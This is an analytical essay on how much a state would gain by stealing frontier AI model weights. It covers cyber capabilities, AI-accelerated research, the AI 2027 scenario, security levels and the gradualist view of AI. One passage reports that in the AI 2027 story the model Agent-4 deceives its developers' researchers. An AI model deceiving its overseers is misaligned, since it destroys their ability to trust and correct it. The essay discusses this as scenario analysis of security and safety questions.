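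Some security specialists doubt that Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic suggested. A month after its release, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) found that they had reacted much more calmly than governments. But few people had access to the model, and they were using it for defence, so a quiet month is weak evidence of what a hostile state could have done with it. Axios reported that the results also depended on how well people directed the models and checked their work. An intelligence service already employs people who can do that, so it would probably gain more from a stolen copy than an amateur would.

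### Defenders have the same months

Defenders can also use the time before an ability spreads to prepare. Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer" and recommends using it to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build better defensive software and plan for recovery after an attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for this approach, in which defenders accept that an ability will spread and try to reduce the harm it does.

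Patching software is the most direct preparation against hacking. Once every user has installed the patch for a flaw, the flaw is useless to the thief, however good the stolen model is. Epoch AI found that, after Project Glasswing began, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations rose to 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company participating in the project, said frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

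Mythos Preview may not account for all of this increase, because Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. A thief can't exploit flaws that no longer exist, whichever model found them.

The thief also gains less where defenders have been using AI for some time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used internet software tool, had reportedly checked their code with several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A thief searching the same code with the same model would have found little more.

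An invented example shows how much the speed of repair matters. Suppose a stolen model can exploit 1,000 flaws on the day of the theft, and for the next seven months no other attacker has an equally good model. Defenders fix the same share of the remaining flaws each month. The last column shows how much these repairs reduce the thief's total opportunity, where each flaw left open for a month counts as one unit.

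| Share fixed each month | Flaws left after 7 months | Opportunity lost over the 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 698 | 14% |
| 15% | 321 | 35% |
| 30% | 82 | 56% |

Even when defenders repair flaws quickly, the thief has a lot of opportunity, because most of the flaws are still open in the first weeks. (The example ignores the new flaws that come with new software.) A thief who steals an unreleased model gains even more, because defenders don't yet know what is coming, as in the six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

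Once a flaw is found, the developer still has to write a repair, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Large technology companies can do this quickly, but many hospitals, water utilities and local governments can't. In June the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand called on organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren agrees that better security is the right response but expects it to be "a heavy lift". Toner worries that the buffer could be too short if progress is very fast or if infrastructure operators are slow to change.

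Hacking fits only partly on the ability-based side of Nevo's distinction, because the ability needed to enter a network rises as its owner improves the defences, and the owner may be using a newer model than the thief's. Toner thinks the argument that frontier models can always protect against older ones works "to some extent in some cases". It works well for a company that updates its software every day, but a better model elsewhere does not protect an operator that leaves its system unchanged for years, so the stolen copy keeps its value against that operator.

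### Where defence is slower

Defenders would find it much harder to catch up with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. In an essay quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Amodei has argued that biology favours the attacker. A disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, vaccinate people and treat the sick. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but a new vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured, then given to millions of people one at a time.

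Some preparations would help against many diseases. Toner suggests checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against whole families of viruses. All of these take money and years of work, so most would hardly have begun by the end of a five- or six-month window. A model stolen for this purpose would be almost as dangerous at the end of the window as on the first day.

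It is less certain how much such a model would help. Nevo said in 2024 that language models were close to giving useful advice on biological research, but that it was unclear whether they could be "a game changer". Toner later cited OpenAI's assessment that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and concluded that the time to prepare had already begun.

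The theft of a model that can help people make biological weapons also matters less once an open-weight model can give the same help, though the danger of an attack remains. Until then, the risk depends on who has the copy. A state with experienced weapons scientists would gain little from advice meant for novices. A terrorist group could gain much more, so the greatest biological danger from a state's theft may be that the copy leaks again.

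## Why those who expect AGI soon call a few months decisive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as a human expert. Many people who expect it within a few years think it will come from AI doing AI research, with each model helping to build the next one faster. On this short-timeline view, the few months that a theft gains could settle which country leads in AI, or whether anyone has time to make the technology safe. The argument has four premises:

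1. Developers will soon have a model that makes AI research several times faster.
2. A thief who runs a copy of that model gets much of the same speed.
3. When research goes that fast, a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in capability.
4. The leader can turn such a gap into lasting power, or spend it on safety work, and a theft takes that chance away.

If any of these is false, a theft still brings the temporary advantage worked out earlier, but probably nothing decisive.

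### How a speed-up can leave a lasting gain

The simple case assumed that a stolen model does nothing for the thief's own research. Suppose instead that it multiplies the thief's research speed by m. The thief is L months behind, so its engineers would have needed L months to reach the stolen model's level. They now need L/m months, which saves

L − L/m = L(1 − 1/m) months.

A stolen model is no longer useful once the thief's own models are as good. But every later model the thief builds still arrives months sooner than it would have without the theft.

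| Research-speed multiplier m | Months saved, 7-month lag | Months saved, 3-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 2.7 |

Doubling research speed saves half the lag, and no speed-up can save more than the whole lag. At 14 ECI points a year, saving 4.7 months makes the thief's models 5.4 points better than they would otherwise be in every later month. Over a year, that adds up to 65 point-months, more than twice the 28.6 that the stolen copy provides while it is better than the thief's own models. If research speeds up by only 10% (m = 1.1), this lasting gain is only 9 point-months.

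The formula assumes that the copy helps from the day of the theft, that the thief has enough chips to use it fully, and that m stays constant. It also assumes that the thief must redo all the research between its own level and the stolen model's. A thief that could train the copy further might skip some of that work and save up to L months.

A less obvious assumption is that the thief's own models don't help its researchers. If those models already multiply research speed by n, the theft saves only L(1 − n/m). The thief's models are about as good as the victim's were L months ago, so n is roughly what m was then. If the victim's models have tripled research speed for the past year, a thief seven months behind already has models that do the same, and the theft saves it no research time. The lasting gain is therefore large only while m is rising quickly, as people who expect AGI soon predict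 it will.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known version of the argument is a story. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described month by month how AI might develop up to the end of 2027, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, although their median estimates were somewhat later. The scenario attracted attention partly because Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written an earlier one in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that it could pass for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. (The blog belongs to Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*.)

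In the story, the American company OpenBrain leads the world, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. Chinese intelligence believes it can copy OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. China could take the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk being locked out.

In the AI 2027 scenario, China waits before stealing a model from OpenBrain, the leading US developer. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed of its research on better methods, and in February China steals it with an insider's help. OpenBrain detects the transfer the same morning, but too late to stop it. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because China has already moved much of its computing power to a heavily protected site. By August, the Chinese developer DeepCent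 is only two months behind OpenBrain.

The table shows how fast OpenBrain's research goes at each stage. The scenario's multiplier covers only better methods, which account for about half of AI progress in the story. More computing power accounts for the rest, so the last column averages the multiplier with 1 to estimate the effect on overall progress.

| Date in the story | Speed of research on methods | Overall speed of progress |
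|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5× | 1.25× |
| January 2027 | 3× | 2× |
| March 2027 | 4× | 2.5× |
| June 2027 | 10× | 5.5× |
| August 2027 | 25× | 13× |
| September 2027 | 50× | 25.5× |

The formula suggests that China was right to wait. Stealing Agent-1 in mid-2026, with a lag of six months and no useful help from its own models, would have saved it 1.2 months. By February 2027 its own models would have been about as good as Agent-1, and stealing Agent-2 would have saved 2.3 months. So even if a theft of Agent-1 was certain to succeed, waiting was better as long as the later attempt had slightly more than an even chance of success. A real intelligence service could reason the same way and might leave today's models alone to protect its access to a later one.

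In the story, China saves four months, nearly two more than the formula gives. DeepCent trains the stolen model further, and Chinese spies keep passing on OpenBrain's methods until the last spy is caught in August. The four months therefore depend on stolen methods as well as stolen weights, and a thief with only the weights would probably gain less.

In the scenario, China does not steal a second model. After the first theft, OpenBrain closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres, so copying Agent-3, a file of about ten terabytes, would take more than three months. One of the writers later called the choice of a single theft a toss-up, made mainly because OpenBrain and the government could easily make another attempt much harder, and because China, now two or three months behind, had less to gain. The copying time supports that choice, since a theft that takes as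 long as the thief's lag gains nothing.

A researcher who commented on a draft of the scenario disagreed, and thought China would probably have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well. Developers have moved towards smaller models with more training by trial and error, and a thief may be able to compress the data it steals. Limits on outgoing data would therefore protect models less than they do in the scenario.

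### Whether such a model is near

For most of the time since its publication, the AI 2027 scenario looked too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's rapid climb from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. AI's help to researchers was furthest behind, at 17% of the predicted level.

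That changed in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before on tasks with clear answers. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

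Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which puts the real speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. The speed-up surprised people who follow the question closely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

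A 1.7-fold speed-up of progress requires a much larger increase in the work that researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, starting from a doubling:

- Capability depends on training compute as well as on methods. If compute grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for progress to double.
- Researchers need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, research speed grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
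- Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which pushes the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's employees report a speed-up of about 12 times in their own work, which is close to Cotra's figure, though people are often poor judges of their own productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reached a lower estimate using the amount of code Anthropic's staff merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that AI coding tools had at least doubled what a researcher achieves, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

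METR's main estimate could be well off. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic attributed the gains behind that jump to human research.

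A deeper objection is that the evidence comes mostly from tasks that a computer can check. METR's time-horizon results suggest that progress is uneven. In the original results, the length of task that models can complete doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated in 2024, but it similarly cautions that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have sped up as much.

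If humans still have to choose what to research, the research multiplier m could stop rising long before it reaches the scenario's later values. People who expect AGI soon can reply that a model does not need good judgement to double research speed, since coding and running experiments take up so much of the work. That supports a multiplier of 2 or 3, but a multiplier of 25 requires models that can also decide what is worth trying.

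Lifland and colleagues now expect that step soon. They forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Such an AI would be so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Several of their methods extend recent trends, and those give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

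Their forecasts have moved a lot, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the latest one. In July 2025 they moved their estimate for fully automated coding a year and a half later. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer from METR's report. They made the November forecast in response to strong new evidence, but most of it comes from one company, and outsiders cannot see much of it.

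The same figures give a rough estimate of how much time a theft would save today. In some of their calculations, Lifland and colleagues assume that the speed-up from AI was 1.2 in May 2026, and they put it at 1.7 in November. A thief six months behind would have models like those from May, so stealing the November model would save it 6 × (1 − 1.2/1.7), or about 1.8 months, which is a real gain but not a decisive one. If the speed-up, m, rises from 2 to 13 within seven months, as it does between January and August in the story, a thief seven months behind saves almost six months.

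### Whether the thief gets the speed

Anthropic gets its speed-up from a model, thousands of chips to run it, and staff who have organised their work around it, but a thief copies only the model. In a comment Mowshowitz quotes, the forecaster Peter Wildeford says AI companies use their own models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as members of the public do. That figure is a loose guess, but running a few hundred copies clearly would not transform a national research effort.

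Cotra's square-root rule gives a rough idea of how much the shortage of chips would slow the thief. Suppose the model raises the victim's research labour tenfold, so that AI does nine tenths of the work. The table shows what happens if the thief can run only enough copies of the model to supply part of that extra labour, again assuming that methods make up half of progress.

| Extra AI labour, compared with the victim's | Total research labour | Speed of research on methods | Overall speed of progress |
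|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 10× | 3.2× | 2.1× |
| Half | 5.5× | 2.3× | 1.7× |
| A tenth | 1.9× | 1.4× | 1.2× |

A thief with half the extra labour keeps more than half of the speed-up, because the first AI researchers add more than the last ones do. A thief with a tenth gets little. (All the multipliers compare the thief with its own earlier pace. It would also have fewer chips for experiments, so it would start from a slower pace than the victim.)

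A Chinese thief could be in either position. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has almost all of China's computing power by August, which is about 10% of the world's, while OpenBrain alone has 20%. DeepCent therefore has half as many chips as its victim and does research about half as fast. China's real share is also about 10%, but many companies share it and use much of it to serve customers. A single company with a stolen model might be close to the last row of the table. A government that pooled the country's chips could get much nearer to the middle row, but pooling them would take time, and in the story it begins more than half a year before the theft.

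The stolen model might also have learned to use its developer's internal tools, which the thief may not have, and the thief's researchers would need to learn what the model does well. In the story, DeepCent has to "scramble" to run Agent-2 efficiently. Setting up the copy probably takes only weeks if the thief prepares, but a delay of weeks leaves the thief further behind when the victim is accelerating. By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain makes a year's progress in its methods every week.

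So a thief would gain some of the speed, but it would gain a large share only if it were a major power that had gathered its chips in advance. In the scenario, Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 and fails. Even if it had succeeded, it would have gained little speed, because it has no large AI project.

### Why each month would matter more

The same lag in months becomes a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. In the scenario, DeepCent's research on methods runs at ten times the old speed in August, as OpenBrain's did in June, so DeepCent is two months behind. During those two months, OpenBrain's research speeds up from 10 to 25 times the old speed, so it makes progress in methods that would once have taken between 20 and 50 months.

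In that world, a two-month lead would equal 11 to 26 months of overall progress, or 13 to 30 points at the ECI's current trend. A seven-month lag today amounts to about 8 points. The two-month lead would be a larger gap in capability than any that Chinese companies have faced since 2023.

Critics answer that progress will not stay this fast, because easy discoveries run out and experiments still need chips. If AI research reached a ceiling, the leader would get there first and the thief would then catch up. *AI 2027* accepts part of this. In one example it uses to describe the multiplier, research becomes 100 times as fast, and the cost of training a model like GPT-4 halves five to ten times within weeks or months before the gains level off.

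Those who expect AGI soon reply that any ceiling may be far above today's models. Five to ten halvings would make training 32 to 1,000 times cheaper, and only the leader would have that advantage until the thief caught up. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders cannot test it.

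So even if research accelerates, the gap may be wide only briefly. Whether that matters depends on what the leader can do with the advantage before the thief catches up.

### What the leader could do with its months

In the scenario, American defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead could make AI good enough at cyberwarfare to leave an opponent unable to see or defend itself. They also worry that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that discourages a first strike. If such an advantage let the leading country disable another's weapons or AI projects, it could make its lead permanent.

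The American nuclear monopoly is a counterexample, because being the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 did not give the United States lasting control over the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, and using them to stop a rival programme would have meant starting another war. A country with a large lead in AI would face similar obstacles. It would have to trust untested systems with an attack on a nuclear power, and it would need to build any new weapons that its AI designed.

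People with short timelines reply that nuclear weapons did not help anyone invent better weapons, whereas an AI that does research can widen its own lead. A cyberattack also needs no new factories. These are reasons to take seriously the possibility that a lead of months would bring lasting power, but nothing comparable has ever happened, and this is the part of the argument with the least evidence.

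The thief is also unlikely to be the one who gains such power. In *AI 2027*, China is still behind after a very successful theft, and because it has fewer chips, the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink. The theft mainly prevents the United States from having a long, safe lead.

That loss could still be decisive because it leaves less time to deal with safety problems. In the story, OpenBrain's researchers find signs in September 2027 that its newest model, Agent-4, is deceiving them. They want to go back to an older model until they understand what is wrong, but the company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind. If DeepCent kept up its pace, a four-month pause would put OpenBrain two months behind, whereas with the six-month lead it had before the theft, it would still have been two months ahead.

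There are two good reasons to doubt that a theft would harm the leader this much. The leader might not have used the time for safety. It also has American competitors. OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind at the start of the story, so one of them might overtake it if it stopped for six months. The US government could require all American companies to stop together, but it could not impose the same rule on a foreign state with a stolen model. The theft therefore does the most harm to a leader whose government is willing to slow its whole industry. It does less harm if the two countries can agree to slow down together, which Lifland and colleagues recommend.

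Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a group working on protection against the most capable states, warns in the talk *Security* that an intruder able to copy weights might also be able to sabotage the training or use of a model. Once AI research is accelerating by itself, Thiergart argued, even a short setback might put the leader behind for good. Nobody knows whether the leader would have days, weeks or months to recover. Sabotage would remain a danger even if China had caught up and no longer had a reason to steal.

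### Protection before the threshold

On the short-timeline view, a developer's defences have to be ready before a model can greatly speed up research, because the developer cannot recover a stolen copy. RAND's five security levels describe how strong those defences would need to be. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), prepared for *AI 2027*, uses a version in which a company reaches a level when it has a 95% chance of preventing the corresponding class of attacker from stealing its best model's weights within two months.

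| Level | Attacker | Budget of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers who are not focused on this target | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence services | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

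Dean estimated that moving from level 3 to level 5 would take about 12 months even if the government made it a top priority. Security professionals polled at workshops mostly agreed that companies would need government help and more than six months. Level 5 takes so long partly because it may require cutting data centres off from the internet, checking hardware suppliers, and guarding against employees recruited or threatened by a foreign state.

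If the latest forecasts are right, leading companies may not reach level 5 security before AI surpasses the best human researchers. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to do so at some point in 2027. Security assessments reported this month placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or below, and a company at level 3 that began a full effort now, with government support, would reach level 5 around December 2027. In a May 2025 talk, when Thiergart thought most leading companies were moving from level 2 to level 3, Thiergart called for level 5 within one to two years and described the work as probably three years late.

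Weaker measures could help in the meantime. Limiting how much data can leave a data centre can stretch a theft from hours to months, though it does not make theft impossible. Slowing a theft protects best against the closest rivals, because a three-month delay removes the whole gain for a thief three months behind but still leaves a five-month gain for one eight months behind.

A developer that protected its weights could still lose its know-how. Dean assumed that about 1,000 people at a leading company knew enough to reproduce important methods from memory. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps its weights too. Dividing employees into groups that know only part of the work would reduce this risk, but it would also slow the developer down and so reduce its lead. Thiergart warned that the strict separation usual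 in secret government programmes would slow companies down too much.

It is also hard to tell when the threshold is close. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning that applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed that line in mid-July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. If level 5 takes a year to build, a company that waits for such a warning before starting could have an unprotected model for most of the period when, on the short-timeline view, a theft would do the most damage.

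## Why those who expect gradual change call the gain brief

People who expect gradual change mostly accept that a stolen model would put a rival some months ahead, but they doubt that the rival could do much with those months. They argue that a country gains from AI by using it throughout its economy and armed forces, which takes years. They also argue that no single model can set off runaway progress, because AI research needs chips, experiments and human judgement. Meanwhile, a stolen model stays as it was when it was stolen, and free open-weight models catch up with it. If all of this is true, one theft does little to change the balance of power between countries.

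The fullest statement of the gradualist view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Like most of the arguments cited here, theirs is about AI in general, so applying it to stolen weights takes some inference.

### Adoption takes years

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, and to take about as long to have its effect. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, such as the large language model, turning it into products, and the slow adoption of those products by people and organisations. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

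Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of reasoning models, which hardly anyone was using nearly a year after the first ones came out. Use rose sharply only when GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically. A spy who stole a reasoning model during that year would have obtained something that most of the developer's own customers weren't using.

The historical case comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Ding argues that countries have risen more by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries than by dominating the newest industry. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States pulled ahead economically, partly because it had many ordinary mechanical engineers who could bring new machine tools into all kinds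 of factories. Ding and Allan Dafoe have made a similar argument about armed forces, which took decades to absorb electricity.

American policy documents contain the same idea. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says slow adoption, especially in large established organisations, is holding back the benefits of AI. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* calls diffusion the mechanism that turns technical capability into geopolitical leverage.

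Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI raises output by 10% wherever people use it well, that a stolen model would raise it by 12% instead, and that a fifth of the thief's economy uses AI well. On the first day, the theft adds 0.4% to national output. If that gain shrinks steadily to zero over seven months, it is worth about 0.12% of one year's output. Raising the share of the economy that uses AI well from 20% to 24% would add 0.4% every year that the country kept those extra users.

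For an economy of China's size, 0.12% of a year's output is still more than $20 billion, which is far more than a theft would cost. But a state that stole a model could probably not collect most of that gain, because offering the model to thousands of companies would make it easy for the victim to recognise. The state would have to choose between keeping the theft secret and using the model widely.

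This argument has two large gaps. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede one of them, which is that attackers don't have to go through slow organisational adoption. A hacking unit can use a stolen model as soon as it runs, however slowly the country's hospitals and ministries adopt AI.

The other gap is that AI companies adopt AI much faster than anyone else. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) collects some of the evidence. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most went from about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. A thief that mainly wants to speed up its own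 AI research needs only a few laboratories to change how they work.

### Whether research can run away

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated this question with Kokotajlo in a November episode titled *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagree about a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves by many orders of magnitude by repeatedly finding better methods for building AI, with roughly the same chips and real-world data. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

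That date for full automation is late only compared with Kokotajlo's forecast. Patel's earlier interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu has a section headed "AGI will take another 3 decades". Full automation and AGI may not mean quite the same thing, but the gradualists' dates seem to have moved closer too.

In August 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, doubted that a rapid take-off was under way because the leading models were clustering around similar scores. Believers in a rapid take-off had predicted that one model would improve itself and leave the others behind. His doubt was reasonable on the evidence then, but it came before this year's signs that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

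Narayanan has responded to those signs and expects people to remain the bottleneck. Narayanan argues that researchers can hand an AI any work they understand well enough to specify as a task, but that they keep the work between tasks, which is essential and hard to define. Software companies are a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code at many of them, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off.

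Some limits on AI progress come from outside the laboratory. Cotra describes one in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan. Even with a better training method, a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to make mistakes in the real world before it can learn from them, and few customers want to be affected by those mistakes.

The strongest reply comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress. Once AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. If doubling total research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, each doubling in efficiency then comes sooner than the one before. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that software is probably improving fast enough to meet this condition.

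But the condition is stricter if AI researchers have to wait for experiments. Under the square-root rule used earlier, in which labour and experiments matter equally, r has to be greater than 2. The table assumes r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes a year.

| What limits research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 12 months | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | 6 months |
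| Labour and a fixed supply of experiments | 12 months | 13.5 months | 15.1 months | 17 months |

The same AI produces an explosion in one row and a slowdown in the other. Forethought's side can answer that the supply of experiments isn't fixed, because more efficient software lets each experiment use less compute. How much that helps depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss breakthroughs, such as the transformer, that help only at large scale and that automated researchers limited to small experiments might miss.

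Data could be another limit. Developers might need millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) looks for a data shortage severe enough to stop progress from accelerating and does not find a convincing one, although the shortage would slow it. Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) also supports this view. Patel and the Princeton student Jerry Han compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating it artificially, which AI researchers can do without experts in other fields.

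Patel used to expect superintelligence in "the better part of a decade" at the earliest, but this year began to expect AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and this autumn an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. Patel agrees with Ord that such models show little sign of asking deep new questions, but replies that this one solved the problem without that ability. AI research may need it even less, because a company mainly wants to know whether a change makes its models better.

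This is good evidence against relying on human judgement to remain a permanent bottleneck. It is weaker evidence against a bottleneck in chips, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas the only way to test some training methods is to train a large model with them. Patel's critics add that somebody still has to choose what to measure. Patel answers that researchers already have general measures, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.

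So the claim that no single model can set off runaway progress is much less secure than it was a year ago. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) already treats it as conditional, defending the "normal technology" framework as correct "unless/until there's a discontinuity". But a thief would have fewer chips to experiment with than its victim, so its progress might slow down even if the victim's was accelerating.

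### What free models do to the price

Gradualists think a stolen model loses its value quickly because free models soon catch up. Banerjee doubted that stolen weights would sell for $100 million, since a buyer would pay only for their advantage over a free model. If an equally good open-weight model will appear in five months, a buyer at that price would pay an average of $20 million a month for an advantage that keeps shrinking.

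The market would also be small. Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build AGI would be interested, and those countries have the best models of their own. A buyer could not stop the seller from selling the same file to someone else, which would lower the price further.

Narayanan and Kapoor think adversaries, especially states, can match frontier abilities within months. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) gives a reason to expect this to continue. American companies have far more computing power, data and users than the developers of open models. Lambert would have expected their lead to grow, but it stayed at about six months. In February, Lambert forecast that open models would remain six to nine months behind. Many companies also install an open model once and never replace it if it works well enough, so ordinary users may not want the improvement a stolen model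 offers.

Know-how seems to spread without much help from spies. In The Substack Post's *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, Patel was surprised by how briefly any company had stayed ahead, and suggested that poached staff, rumours and reverse engineering might be the reason. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* claims that benchmark leads change hands monthly and bring no lasting advantage. That is roughly true of companies, but American companies held every ECI record between 2023 and the end of 2025, so the lead did not pass to another country.

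A low resale price is also a poor guide to what a copy is worth to the thief. A government might gain a great deal by using a stolen model to read a rival's military plans, but no buyer would pay it for that. The thief can also train the copy further, so the model need not stay as it was when stolen.

Banerjee makes an exception for an unreleased model that makes research five times as fast. Such a model could let a lagging country overtake the leader. By the formula in the previous section, a thief seven months behind could save up to 5.6 months by stealing it, or up to 4.2 months if the thief's own models already doubled its research speed. No free alternative would exist, and the developer might never publish anything comparable.

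Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government arrives within a year. As Patel (2026) summarises in *Paul Christiano*, China could steal the model in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the American companies could then no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. Christiano wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets.

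If Christiano is right about the timing, it hardly matters that open-weight models would catch up at today's pace. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that even a narrow lead could be decisive if progress leads to superintelligence, whereas a country does better to concentrate on adoption if progress is limited and uneven. It also lists leaked weights among the things that could make catching up easy. A government can therefore safely cite rivals' quick catch-up as a reason to protect weights less only if it knows that they would catch up quickly without stealing.

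### Three cases from the Cold War

In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union exploded a near copy on 29 August 1949. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that espionage had saved the Soviet Union one or two years. The design was soon out of date, since Soviet physicists tested a lighter and much more powerful bomb of their own in 1951. But the first bomb had already permanently ended the American monopoly.

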